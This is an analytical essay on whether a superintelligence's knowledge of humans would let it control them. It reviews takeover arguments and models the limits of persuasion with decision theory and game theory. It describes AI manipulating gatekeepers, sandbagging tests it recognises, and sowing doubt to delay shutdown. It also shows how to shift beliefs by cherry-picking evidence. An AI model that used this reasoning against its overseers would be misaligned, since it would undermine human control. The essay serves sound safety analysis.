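# Would a superintelligence that knows far more than humans be able to control them?

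## The argument that knowing more means controlling

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet, and researchers disagree about whether people could control one. One argument that they could not is that whoever knows more about the other party can do more with that knowledge. A superintelligence would know far more about humans than they would know about it, so on this argument it could get its way against them.

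A mechanic looking at a rattling car may know what is wrong and what the repair should cost, while the owner knows neither. The mechanic can then sell the owner a new gearbox when the car only needs a bolt tightened. The mechanic has an information advantage, which means knowing more than the other party about something that matters to the outcome. But the owner can still ask a second garage or drive home with the rattle. Much of the dispute about superintelligence is over whether people would keep options like these.

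"Superintelligence" needs defining because the word is now used loosely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even the combined intelligence of humanity, and humans would face a very different opponent in each case. In 2026 it also became a label for AI in general. The podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, writes of a "newly-rebranded field" and links to a White House executive order entitled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The systems on sale today are not superintelligent in either of the first two senses.

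### Three kinds of knowledge

The mechanic has three kinds of advantage. The first is knowledge of the subject, meaning the facts, arguments and techniques that bear on the matter under discussion, such as how gearboxes work. The second is knowledge of the person, which covers someone's psychology, history and likely reactions. After a few visits, the mechanic knows that this owner dislikes arguments and needs the car by Monday. The third is knowledge of the contest, meaning what each party knows about the other's plans, abilities and tests. The mechanic may have a fair idea whether the owner will get a second quote, while the owner has no idea whether the mechanic pads bills.

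It is possible to have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A chatbot can know a great deal about medicine and nothing about the patient typing the question, and a con artist can read a victim well without knowing any finance. Evidence that an AI is strong in one kind of knowledge is therefore only weak evidence that it is strong in the others.

Knowledge of the contest is the easiest kind to overlook. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes an analogy for it from Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire someone to run it. Many adults apply, and all of them can seem reasonable in an interview, a work trial or a reference. The child knows too little about business, but the bigger problem is that the child can't tell an honest applicant from a dishonest one.

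### Control and influence

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a usable definition of losing control in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and are in charge on Earth in the sense that humans are now. An audience member or Donald Trump would then have as little hope of stopping them as one citizen has of stopping the US military. Including the president matters because a president has the formal authority to stop many things, and that authority no longer works in a takeover.

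Decisive control is power over outcomes that the other side cannot stop or reverse. A newspaper that swings an election has only influence, meaning power over some decisions, because voters can remove the winner at the next election.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a looser definition, treating control as people's ability to set goals and reach them, with no need for power over any other thing. By that definition, people have long been able to lose some control to AI far below superintelligence. The definition is sensible, but it makes the conclusion too easy to reach, since a video feed that takes up someone's evening would count as a small loss of control, so Christiano's claim is the one worth testing.

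Christiano thinks an AI takeover is a real possibility. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at roughly even, though he adds that no model or reference class yields that number and that any figure is a subjective opinion. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%.

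### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument from knowledge runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence will know far more about humans than humans know about it.
2. That knowledge will let it predict what people do and steer them.
3. Its steering will extend to the people and institutions able to stop it.
4. Those people and institutions cannot remove the advantage in time.

Therefore it gains decisive control.

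The argument works only if every step holds. An AI could know everything about us and still predict us badly, or it could influence millions of shoppers but not the few dozen people who can cut the power. The argument also covers only what a superintelligence could do if its goals conflicted with ours, and whether they would conflict is a separate dispute.

"Steer" can refer to persuasion in general or to manipulation in particular. Persuasion is any communication meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the person's reasoning, for example through deception or pressure. The argument works with or without manipulation, since a superintelligence might win people over with sound arguments for a course of action that happens to suit it.

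### How the argument developed

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide audience, lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that an AI might have, along with skills such as hacking and technology research. Its uses, according to Bostrom, include recruiting human supporters and persuading gatekeepers to release a confined AI. The second use is a small-scale example of premise 3, with the gatekeeper in the role of the institution.

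The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest early statement of premise 1. He wrote that AI would win "with brains rather than brawn", unlike the robots that fight people in films, and that people might not know that a manipulative AI was causing their troubles. In his example, a company named Omniscience supplies everyone with a talking electronic companion. All the companions connect to one central AI, which combines what it learns about each customer into a model of society that includes who is friends with whom, who influences whom, which ideas will spread and how to help them spread.

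Hibbard then compares this model with that of a self-driving car. The passenger's model of the world includes what the car knows about the road, and also things it doesn't know, such as the office she is going to. Engineers share her wider view, so they can write safeguards into the car. They also designed most of the car's model, whereas the AI learned the Omniscience model from data, and that model is too big for any human to understand. So nobody can write the safeguards, and the chief executive, unable to follow what the machine has found, tells it to maximise profits. The asymmetry in this story is that the AI knows a lot about people and they cannot understand what it knows. Hibbard goes on to treat being predicted by other agents as a problem that an AI design should solve, which would widen the gap by making the AI harder for people to predict.

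At Davos, the historian Yuval Noah Harari expressed premise 2 as a formula, B × C × D = AHH, meaning that biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data equals the ability to hack humans (Harari 2020, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*). He argued that a system that understands people better than they understand themselves can predict their feelings and decisions, then manipulate them, and eventually decide for them. The Gestapo and the KGB wanted this ability, he said, but nobody then had enough biological knowledge, computing power and data.

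Harari also reached premise 3. He asked what becomes of a country when somebody in San Francisco or Beijing holds the full medical and personal history of its every politician, judge and journalist, and answered that whoever has enough data does not need to send soldiers. But the hackers in his speech are governments and corporations using AI, so applying the formula to an AI that acts for itself takes an extra step in the argument. The formula is also a slogan, since nothing in the speech shows that the three quantities multiply or that their product has no ceiling.

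By 2025 the argument had moved into papers on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act by themselves. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) list persuasion, deception and programming among the capabilities an AI could learn from human behaviour or from training by reward. They argue that an AI with such skills at a superhuman level would be dangerous if it also had agency, even if its flaws were no worse than ordinary human ones. They therefore propose building systems that understand the world, including people, without pursuing goals in it. If they are right that this is possible, knowledge without agency does not lead to control.

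Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) depends less on a superintelligence having any particular skill. A person playing a top chess program cannot predict which moves will beat them but can be quite sure of losing, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of a conflict with a superintelligence. The analogy supports the conclusion that humans would lose, but not the individual premises behind it. It also assumes that the conflict would resemble chess, where both sides follow fixed rules, start from equal positions and cannot shut each other down.

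In the same year Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published *Control Inversion*, which argues that superintelligent agents would draw power away from the people who build them. For Aguirre, meaningful human control requires that people can comprehend the system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. His best-known illustration is a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or ten forty-hour weeks. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, well-meaning staff start to work around a boss who is hardly ever there, and authority shifts to whoever can act in real time. The executive loses track of the contest simply by falling behind, without anyone having studied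 the executive's psychology, so the illustration strongly supports premise 4 but is nearly irrelevant to premise 2.

The claim has since become widespread. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal essay, mentions in passing the possibility of a superintelligence "predicting and neutralizing any attempt to limit it". On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote that many people would get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" and that he might be among them. To "one-shot" an opponent in a video game is to kill them with a single hit. Musk's post shows only that the idea has become familiar, because he offered no evidence and named no system able to do this, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) points out.

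### Where critics attack it

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic ones. Comparing opposing chains of reasoning, they found that the two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about present facts. The argument from knowledge fits that pattern, since each of its premises is a forecast or a causal claim.

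One reply to premise 1 is that developers can also study an AI in ways that it cannot study them. They can copy it, rerun it, read its internal states and test it thousands of times, and nobody can do that to a person. However, Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano told a Toronto audience that AI systems can become aware of a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. Developers therefore learn less from a test that the system recognises.

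The objection to premise 2 is that knowing people does not make them predictable or easy to influence. One version appeals to chaos, the tendency of small unknowns to grow until they ruin a forecast. Another appeals to evolution. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that we should not expect brief contact with an untrusted party to easily change people's important actions, presumably because people who were swayed that easily would have fared badly. But the same essay also says that friends and partners probably influence people far more than media do, and that this kind of influence has been limited by the time it takes. An AI companion or tutor has that time, and it may also have people's trust if they come to have good reason to rely on AI.

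Premise 3 is the most political part of the argument. In Gibbs's report, Christiano supports it by arguing that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the AI could create so much confusion that an ordinary person would not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. This argument needs only a weak version of premise 2, because the AI would have to keep its opponents from agreeing but would not have to control anyone's mind.

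Critics answer that people have often coordinated against better-informed powers. *slightly super persuasion will do*, on the forum LessWrong, contains a related reply that there is something close to an efficient market for power, and that the people in it adapt to each new exploit in a way that software does not. A scenario on the same page suggests that an AI might need to persuade people of only one thing, which most of them would like to believe: that the problem of aligning it with human interests is solved. Once everyone is convinced, the AI speeds up work on robots that could run civilisation without people, and then takes over.

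Another objection to premise 3 is that the people an AI persuades may not be able to give it full control. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even an AI that had manipulated people into granting it control would still have to pass institutional and technical chokepoints, such as mandatory authorisations. In the paper's simulation, these set the more intelligent agent back proportionally more. To see why, suppose a human team spends 100 days searching for a solution and 10 days waiting for approval. An agent that searches ten times as fast finishes in 20 days instead of 110, so it is 5.5 times as fast overall. If the wait is 50 days, it is only 2.5 times as fast. But this assumes the wait is fixed. People staff many chokepoints, and if premise 3 is true of them, the AI could persuade them to shorten the wait or approve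 the request without proper review.

As for premise 4, the AI scientist Yann LeCun expects the advantage to cancel out. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning from an interview, an AI that tries to persuade someone will first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. Breakthroughs will also spread quickly, so no single actor will keep a lasting lead. This is the most direct answer to the argument, because it lets people borrow the knowledge they lack. But the assistant's owner then has to know whose side it is on, and so is back in the position of Cotra's eight-year-old. Roman Yampolskiy, the pessimist whom the same paper compares with LeCun, adds that the defence would have to work every time, since an existential failure allows no second attempt.

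Defenders of premise 4 can also point to the requirements for stopping an AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity. An organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit to support the information requirement. To contest power, people must be able to tell when an interference is arbitrary, and they might not be able to if the gap in ability is large enough. Neither point rules out human control. The first paper suggests automated monitoring, rehearsed responses and limits on what a system may do, none of which requires a person to understand every decision.

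### Other routes to the same end

Much of the writing on AI takeover is about weapons, hacking and industrial power, not understanding people. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought in which the first actor with superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage" through new weapons, cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, drone swarms and an explosion in industrial output. On this view, a small lead would also keep growing, because AI would speed up AI research. Christiano's second lecture covers politics and persuasion, but also hacking, drones, robots and new weapons.

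A rough way to separate the cases is to ask whether the route would still work if the AI knew nothing about human psychology. An engineered pathogen would still work, but talking a guard into opening a door would not. Some cases fall in between, such as an intrusion that begins with a well-judged email to an employee.

People might also lose control without being outwitted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, people's current means of influence, such as voting and consumer choice, will gradually weaken. AI Impacts describes a related argument, in which people hand most decisions to AI because it makes better ones. It also gives a counterargument, that people already own software far superior to them at many tasks and do not seem disempowered by it.

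So even if the argument from knowledge fails, people could still lose control in some other way. An impressive AI hack also does not show that AI can control a parliament's decisions.

### Powerful AI and powerless humans

Even if a superintelligence became very powerful, humans would not necessarily lose control. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes power-to, the capacity to get things done, from power-over, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. One party can gain power-to without making anyone else worse off: a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and everyone else grows healthier. The standard reason for expecting AI to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, but that is a reason to seek power-to. Concluding directly from this that AI would disempower humans confuses the two kinds of power.

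The argument from knowledge avoids this mistake, because steering people is power-over by definition. It still leaves open Bales's next question of what kind of loss would follow. He distinguishes domination, in which AI holds illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the means to build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its say in where civilisation goes. Christiano's takeover combines domination and disenfranchisement, neither of which strictly requires incapacitation. Bales imagines, for example, AI systems that run the rest of the galaxy while people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well.

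Bales also questions whether a superintelligence would have a motive to control people. An AI would want power over humans in order to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. A weak AI could not get that power, and a strong enough one might not need it, because it would have better workers than us and nothing to fear from us. Bales calls the range in between, where an AI could both gain power over humans and benefit from it, a Goldilocks zone. This suggests that as an AI becomes more capable, it should understand people better but have less need to use that understanding. Manipulation would matter most while people could still shut the AI down, which is also when their checks have the best chance of working. After that, people might be left alone, or an AI with unlimited ambitions might take the resources they live on without trying to persuade them of anything.

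Even inside the zone, force may be a poor choice. People would retaliate, perhaps with AI systems of their own, so an AI might do better to trade with them, as nations often do. Bales accepts that an AI could gain power over people without force, through economic levers and social manipulation, but says this complicates the case for disempowerment. The argument from knowledge is relevant here because retaliation deters only an attacker whom the victims can identify, and the people Hibbard describes do not know that anyone is manipulating them. If covert manipulation on that scale is possible, an AI could use it to avoid the retaliation that makes trade look attractive. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment follows fairly readily from the strongest assumptions about AI, but that the arguments for those assumptions are still speculative and the question is unsettled.

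## What mathematics shows about information and control

Premise 2 of the argument connects knowing people with steering them. Several theorems from statistics, control theory and economics make that connection exact. They apply even to a superintelligence when their assumptions hold, but real people and real AI systems meet only some of those assumptions.

### More information never hurts a lone decision-maker

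The American statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every purpose. Someone with a sharp photograph of a suspect can blur it, and so can make any decision that someone with a blurred copy could make, but the holder of the blurred copy can't recover the sharp one. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the general result. Every rational decision-maker, whatever their goals and starting beliefs, does at least as well with source A as with source B exactly when someone could produce B's signals by adding random noise to A's. Blackwell published the result in two papers, in 1951 and 1953, and credited part of it to Sherman and Stein, according to *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024).

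A person facing a problem alone never loses by learning more, because they can always ignore what they learn. This supports the argument from knowledge, since an AI that studies people cannot lose by it as long as they do not react to being studied.

The theorem counts one party as knowing more than another only if the second party's information is a garbled version of the first's. An AI might know the purchase history of every guard at a data centre, while one of those guards knows only that he is going to resign on Friday. Neither's information is a garbled version of the other's, so the theorem does not rank them, and which is worth more depends on the decision being made. The AI could therefore know vastly more in total, as Premise 1 says, while people still know the one fact that matters for a particular decision.

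The theorem also applies only to those who use their information well. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that if a decision rule does not pick the best action for every state of belief, better data can make the results worse by moving beliefs to where the rule errs. For example, a safety team might halt an AI system whenever any monitor reports something odd. If the team gets ten more monitors, all of them accurate, it may halt the system every hour until somebody turns the monitors off. Giving people more data about an AI therefore does not by itself improve their position. A superintelligence would presumably use its information better than its overseers use theirs, so this point also favours the argument.

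### What one bit is worth

Blackwell's theorem gives no amounts. At MIT, Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much control a given amount of information can add. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a system with n equally likely states is log₂ n bits: 1 bit for a fair coin, 3 bits for a choice among eight. To control a system, one has to lower its entropy. A thermostat, for instance, turns the wide range of temperatures that a room might have into a narrow one. The limit is:

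entropy removed ≤ the most a blind controller could remove + mutual information

A blind controller acts without observing the system, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer. When a controller does observe the system, the mutual information between its reading and the system's state is the number of bits by which the reading reduces uncertainty about the state. Each of those bits adds at most one bit of control beyond what a blind controller can achieve.

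In their simplest example, a switch in a closed box is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and a controller who wants it at 0 can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the switch, neither choice helps, because the switch is still equally likely to be at 0 or 1 afterward. A controller who can see the switch flips it only when it is at 1, so it always ends at 0, which removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty.

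Touchette and Lloyd work out the effect of a faulty sensor in a longer follow-up, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. If the reading is wrong 10% of the time, the switch ends at 0 in 90% of cases. The remaining entropy is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed about 0.53 bits. The sensor therefore supplies only a little over half the information that a perfect one would.

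A controller can lower entropy and still fail. If the sensor is always wrong and the controller acts on its readings, the switch ends at 1 every time. This removes the whole bit of uncertainty but leaves the switch in the wrong position. Touchette and Lloyd therefore treat lower entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended their analysis to a wider class of cost functions.

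The blind term in the formula matters a great deal here, because a controller with a lever that sets the switch to 0 from either position needs no sensor. Much real control over people works like this. A locked door determines where a prisoner sleeps, whatever the warden knows about the prisoner's character. A superintelligence with enough levers of this sort would not need to understand people to control them. Likewise, people with a working off switch would not need to understand the AI.

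Persuasion can resemble the hidden bit example. Suppose an AI has one try at getting a guard to open a door, and either flattering him or hurrying him will work, but not both. If the AI knows nothing about the guard, it succeeds half the time. With a profile that correctly predicts which approach will work 90% of the time, it succeeds 90% of the time. If neither approach works on the guard, the profile doesn't help, because the AI has no other message to send.

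### Knowing without being able to act

Ashby's law of requisite variety, named after the British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, puts a number on this shortage of actions. Count the different disturbances that a regulator may face, and the different responses it can make. If no response turns two disturbances into the same outcome, then:

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

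A doctor who can diagnose nine diseases without error, but has only three drugs that each cure one disease, can cure at most three of the nine. Her diagnoses are already perfect, so better ones would not help. If she had to give every patient the same drug, her diagnoses would make no difference.

The law gives a reason to limit what an AI can do as well as what it can know. It is less reassuring about an AI that can write, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows up to 10³⁰⁰ messages of 100 words. But under the law, responses count as different only if their effects differ, so if all those messages leave the guard in his chair, they count as one action.

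The same law applies to overseers. If a system can go wrong in a thousand ways and each needs its own remedy, a team with fifty remedies cannot correct them all. But the law assumes that the same response to different failures gives different outcomes, and a shutdown is an exception because it stops the machine whatever the machine was doing. People can therefore have far fewer moves than the AI and still stop it, provided that the shutdown works and somebody is willing to use it. This is why premise 3, about the people and institutions able to stop the AI, is so important to the argument.

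### An opponent who can respond

Blackwell's result concerns what *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) calls a game against nature, in which the other side, such as a switch or a disease, has no aims of its own. People do have aims, and they can sometimes make knowledge about them useless by acting unpredictably.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who picks rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, has only a slight bias. But an opponent who knows these percentages can play paper every time, winning 40% of rounds and losing 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points a round. Against a player who picks each move at random a third of the time, the opponent gains nothing on average, even if they know the player's strategy and have read the player's diary and medical records.

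Game theorists would call this an unexploitable strategy, one that guarantees a minimum result even against an opponent who knows the strategy. But an opponent who could foresee each throw would win a full point a round, so the player needs a source of randomness that the opponent cannot see, such as a die under a cup.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that strategies like this exist for both sides in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. Zero-sum means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. His minimax theorem states that each such game has a value v, where one player can guarantee an average of at least v and the other can keep that average from exceeding v. If both play perfectly, neither gains by learning the other's strategy.

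In a game with three players, two can gang up on the third. Suppose each player shows heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two gives them 1 point each. If all three toss fair coins, everybody averages zero. But if two of them secretly toss one coin and both show the result, the third player differs from them half the time, gives up 2 points each time, and so loses 1 point a round on average. The third player has no strategy that can prevent this. Christiano's suggestion that an AI could recruit human allies is worrying because, as in this game, being unpredictable does not protect against an alliance.

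The relation between people and AI is also not zero-sum, since both could gain from trade and both could lose from a war. In non-zero-sum games, a player can still guarantee some minimum result, but it may be much worse than the result of cooperation, and the strategy that secures it may require giving up most of the benefits of playing.

Even between two players with strictly opposed interests, the guarantee can be worth little if the other side has better moves. Some children play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. If only the opponent may use the well, the other player's best strategy is a random mix of rock three times in nine, paper four times and scissors twice, and she still loses a ninth of a point a round on average. The extra move gains the opponent slightly more than knowing about the 40% bias did. If the extra move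 beat everything, her best strategy could guarantee nothing better than losing 1 point every round, even though it would still be unexploitable. Similarly, an AI with much better weapons could defeat people even if it could not read their thoughts at all.

### How well people randomise

People are also bad at being random. For *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students into groups of six. Each student played 300 rounds for money against randomly chosen members of their group. On average, excluding one group that hardly changed its moves, students chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%. A predictor who knew only those averages could win about 0.04 points a round on the scoring above.

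The order of the throws revealed more. Winners tended to repeat their move. In four of the five versions of the game, which differed in how much a win paid, losers tended to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent's. An opponent who knows this can exploit it by following each win with the move the loser has just thrown. The students still earned slightly more on average than they would have by playing randomly, but they were playing against other students with similar habits, and nobody was trying to exploit them. The review *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019) describes producing a random sequence as very demanding in itself, even if the brain can settle on the right mixture of moves.

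Inspectors can avoid that problem by using a die or another random method to choose which tenth of an AI's work to check. The AI then cannot work out which tasks are safe to sabotage, however much it knows about the inspectors. If successful sabotage has a value of 1 to the AI and getting caught has a value of −10, the expected value of sabotage is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the AI should expect to lose by it. This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise sabotage when they check it, which requires knowledge of the subject, and that the AI has something to lose.

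### When an advantage backfires

Outside zero-sum games, knowing more can leave a player worse off. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of almost every combination: information that helps everybody, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the player who does not, or harms both. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) explain in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* that, under certain conditions, a player's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game measures what the information is worth, and more information does not lower that payoff.

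The best-known example of the harm comes from used cars. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) considered sellers who know how good their cars are and buyers who do not. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a car is worth its quality to the seller and 1.5 times that to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands, because a buyer values it more than its owner does.

But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of p/2, so the average car is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, who has to pay p. At a price of 0.80, buyers get a car worth 0.60 to them on average. Cutting the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars drop out. No cars sell at any price, and the sellers lose these sales because buyers know that the sellers know more.

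Akerlof saw the same problem in health insurance, where customers know more than the insurer. An insurer that raised its premiums for older people would keep mainly those who expected to be ill, so many older people could not get cover at a price worth paying. In a 1956 survey of American families, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. Retirement may explain some of the difference, since group insurance was the most common kind and generally went to people healthy enough to work.

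A superintelligence with a reputation for knowing far more than anyone else could run into similar trouble. People might distrust any offer just because the AI had chosen to make it. That distrust would also put an honest AI at a disadvantage, as happens to the honest applicants to Cotra's eight-year-old heir.

This protection depends on people knowing about the gap. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argued that the classic examples of harmful information compare two different games, because what the other players know changes as well. When the comparison is made within one larger game, a player who secretly learns more, while the others' knowledge stays the same, cannot end up worse off.

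In the car market, sellers might gain by hiding that they know more than buyers. If buyers wrongly believe that sellers are as ignorant as they are, they expect an average quality of 0.5 and will pay up to 0.75. At that price three-quarters of the owners sell, the average car is worth about 0.56 to its buyer, and each buyer loses about 0.19 on average. The AI in Hibbard's Omniscience story has this kind of secret advantage.

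There are also games in which nobody has reason to fear a better-informed player. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) proves that more information benefits everyone if one outcome is best for every player. It also proves that whenever the players' interests conflict over which of the best attainable outcomes to choose, there is a game with those possible payoffs in which some player would rather have less information. So how much people should worry about an AI's knowledge depends partly on whether its goals conflict with theirs.

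### The price of refusing

Akerlof's buyers are protected because they can walk away, but the result changes if they need a car more urgently. If a car is worth k times as much to a buyer as to its owner, then at a price p of up to 1, the average car on offer is worth k × p/2 to the buyer, which exceeds the price when k is greater than 2. With k = 3, buyers will pay 1, every owner sells, and buyers come out ahead by 0.5 on average, but one buyer in three pays more than the car is worth to them. Buyers accept this risk only because they need a car more, since nobody's information has changed.

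A patient with a fatal illness may not be able to turn down a drug that only an AI understands. A general may feel just as unable to reject an AI's battle plan if the enemy is already using one. Refusal therefore protects people only if they can do without what they refuse, and often only if their rivals refuse too. As people depend on AI for more of what they need, k rises.

A third option is to bring in somebody who can tell good cars from bad. Akerlof describes merchants who earn their living by identifying quality and guaranteeing it. For AI, this role might be filled by auditors, or by other AI systems that debate the first one in front of a human judge, though people would then need a way to judge the auditors and debaters.

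### What evidence can do to a rational listener

People who deal with an AI will also hear what it says. Kamenica (2019) lists three broad ways to influence behaviour: changing people's incentives, as bribes and threats do; making an action easier; and providing information, which economists study as Bayesian persuasion. Even a Bayesian listener, who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, can be influenced, but only within a strict limit.

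*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to be right. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example by choosing which forensic tests to run, and must report the full result honestly. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation and convict 30% of defendants if the investigation were perfect.

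The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent, so the investigation incriminates 30 of each. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. The prosecutor has raised the conviction rate to 60%, even though the judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

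The judge gains nothing from this information. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones, but she would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without a hearing. Blackwell's theorem still holds, because the information has not made her decisions worse by her own standard. The prosecutor gets the whole benefit, and 30 innocent people are convicted. More information can therefore serve someone else's ends without harming the person who receives it.

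What stops the prosecutor from going further is that a Bayesian's beliefs cannot shift in a predictable direction. Averaged over everything the investigation might find, the judge's later belief must equal her starting one, and it does: 60% × 0.5 + 40% × 0 = 0.3. This leads to a general limit. Let a listener begin by giving a claim a probability of m, and let q be the chance that the evidence raises this to t or more. In all other cases the listener's belief is at least zero, so the average later belief is at least q × t. But that average equals m. Therefore q × t ≤ m, or

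q ≤ m/t

The limit for moving a listener from 1% to 95% is 0.01/0.95, or about 1.05%, however intelligent the persuader is and however much it knows about the listener.

The chance of success when the claim is false is more useful for judging manipulation. If listeners' beliefs are accurate, the claim is false for a fraction 1 − t of those brought exactly to belief t. The chance of bringing someone to t on a false claim is therefore at most m(1 − t) / (t(1 − m)).

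| Starting belief | Belief needed | Highest chance of reaching it | Highest chance if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1.05% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 47% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 45% | 50% | 90% | 82% |

The top row is good news for people, because it shows that a rational listener who finds a claim absurd will almost never come to believe it if it is false. The second row is less comforting, because doubt alone can change many decisions. Suppose an operator would delay shutting down a hospital's AI system if they thought there was a 10% chance that doing so would kill patients, and they initially put the chance at 5%. Even if a shutdown is safe, well-chosen evidence can make this operator hesitate nearly half the time. The confusion that Christiano describes, in which nobody is sure whom to blame, would require only doubts like these.

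Small chances also add up over many listeners. An AI that showed separate evidence to each of about 1,300 people as sceptical as the one in the top row could have a 50% chance of convincing at least one of them of the falsehood. One convinced person might be enough if any of them could release the AI, but not if several had to agree.

In this model, knowing the person means knowing t, the belief at which the listener acts. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) points out that the standard model assumes the prosecutor knows the judge's preferences perfectly, when in practice he may not know what probability of guilt she requires. If she requires 60% and he has designed his investigation to reach 50%, she acquits everyone. If he aims for 70% when 50% would have been enough, he wins convictions in 43% of cases instead of 60%. Matthew Robertson found that when a judge minds a wrongful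 conviction more than she values a just verdict, the prosecutor can still gain from persuasion, but only if he does not underestimate how much she minds. A good psychological profile therefore helps a persuader, but it cannot raise the limit of m/t.

A persuader sometimes does best by staying quiet. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), if the judge already thinks the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty, no investigation can improve the prosecutor's result, because the judge would convict anyway.

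### Listeners who break the rules

The listeners in these proofs differ from real people. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows how the prosecutor produced the evidence and that the prosecutor can neither distort nor conceal what he finds. Someone who talks to an AI often doesn't know what it has left out.

Suppose a claim is false, and each piece of evidence about it has a one-third chance of looking favourable, compared with two-thirds if the claim were true. Each favourable piece then doubles the odds a listener gives the claim. An AI that gathers 33 pieces can expect about 11 favourable ones. If it shows only those 11 to someone who starts at 1% and assumes they are all the evidence there is, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2,048:99, which is a belief of about 95%. By gathering evidence until it has 11 favourable pieces, the AI can do this every time instead of once in about 1,900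 attempts. A listener who also knew about the 22 unfavourable pieces would become more confident that the claim was false.

Listeners can also misinterpret complete evidence. *Inertial Updating* (2023) studies how the persuader's best choice of evidence changes when people update their beliefs in a biased way. Biases do not always help the persuader, since a stubborn listener may change their beliefs less than the evidence warrants. Experiments can measure whether bias does more to help or hinder the persuader for a given audience and subject.

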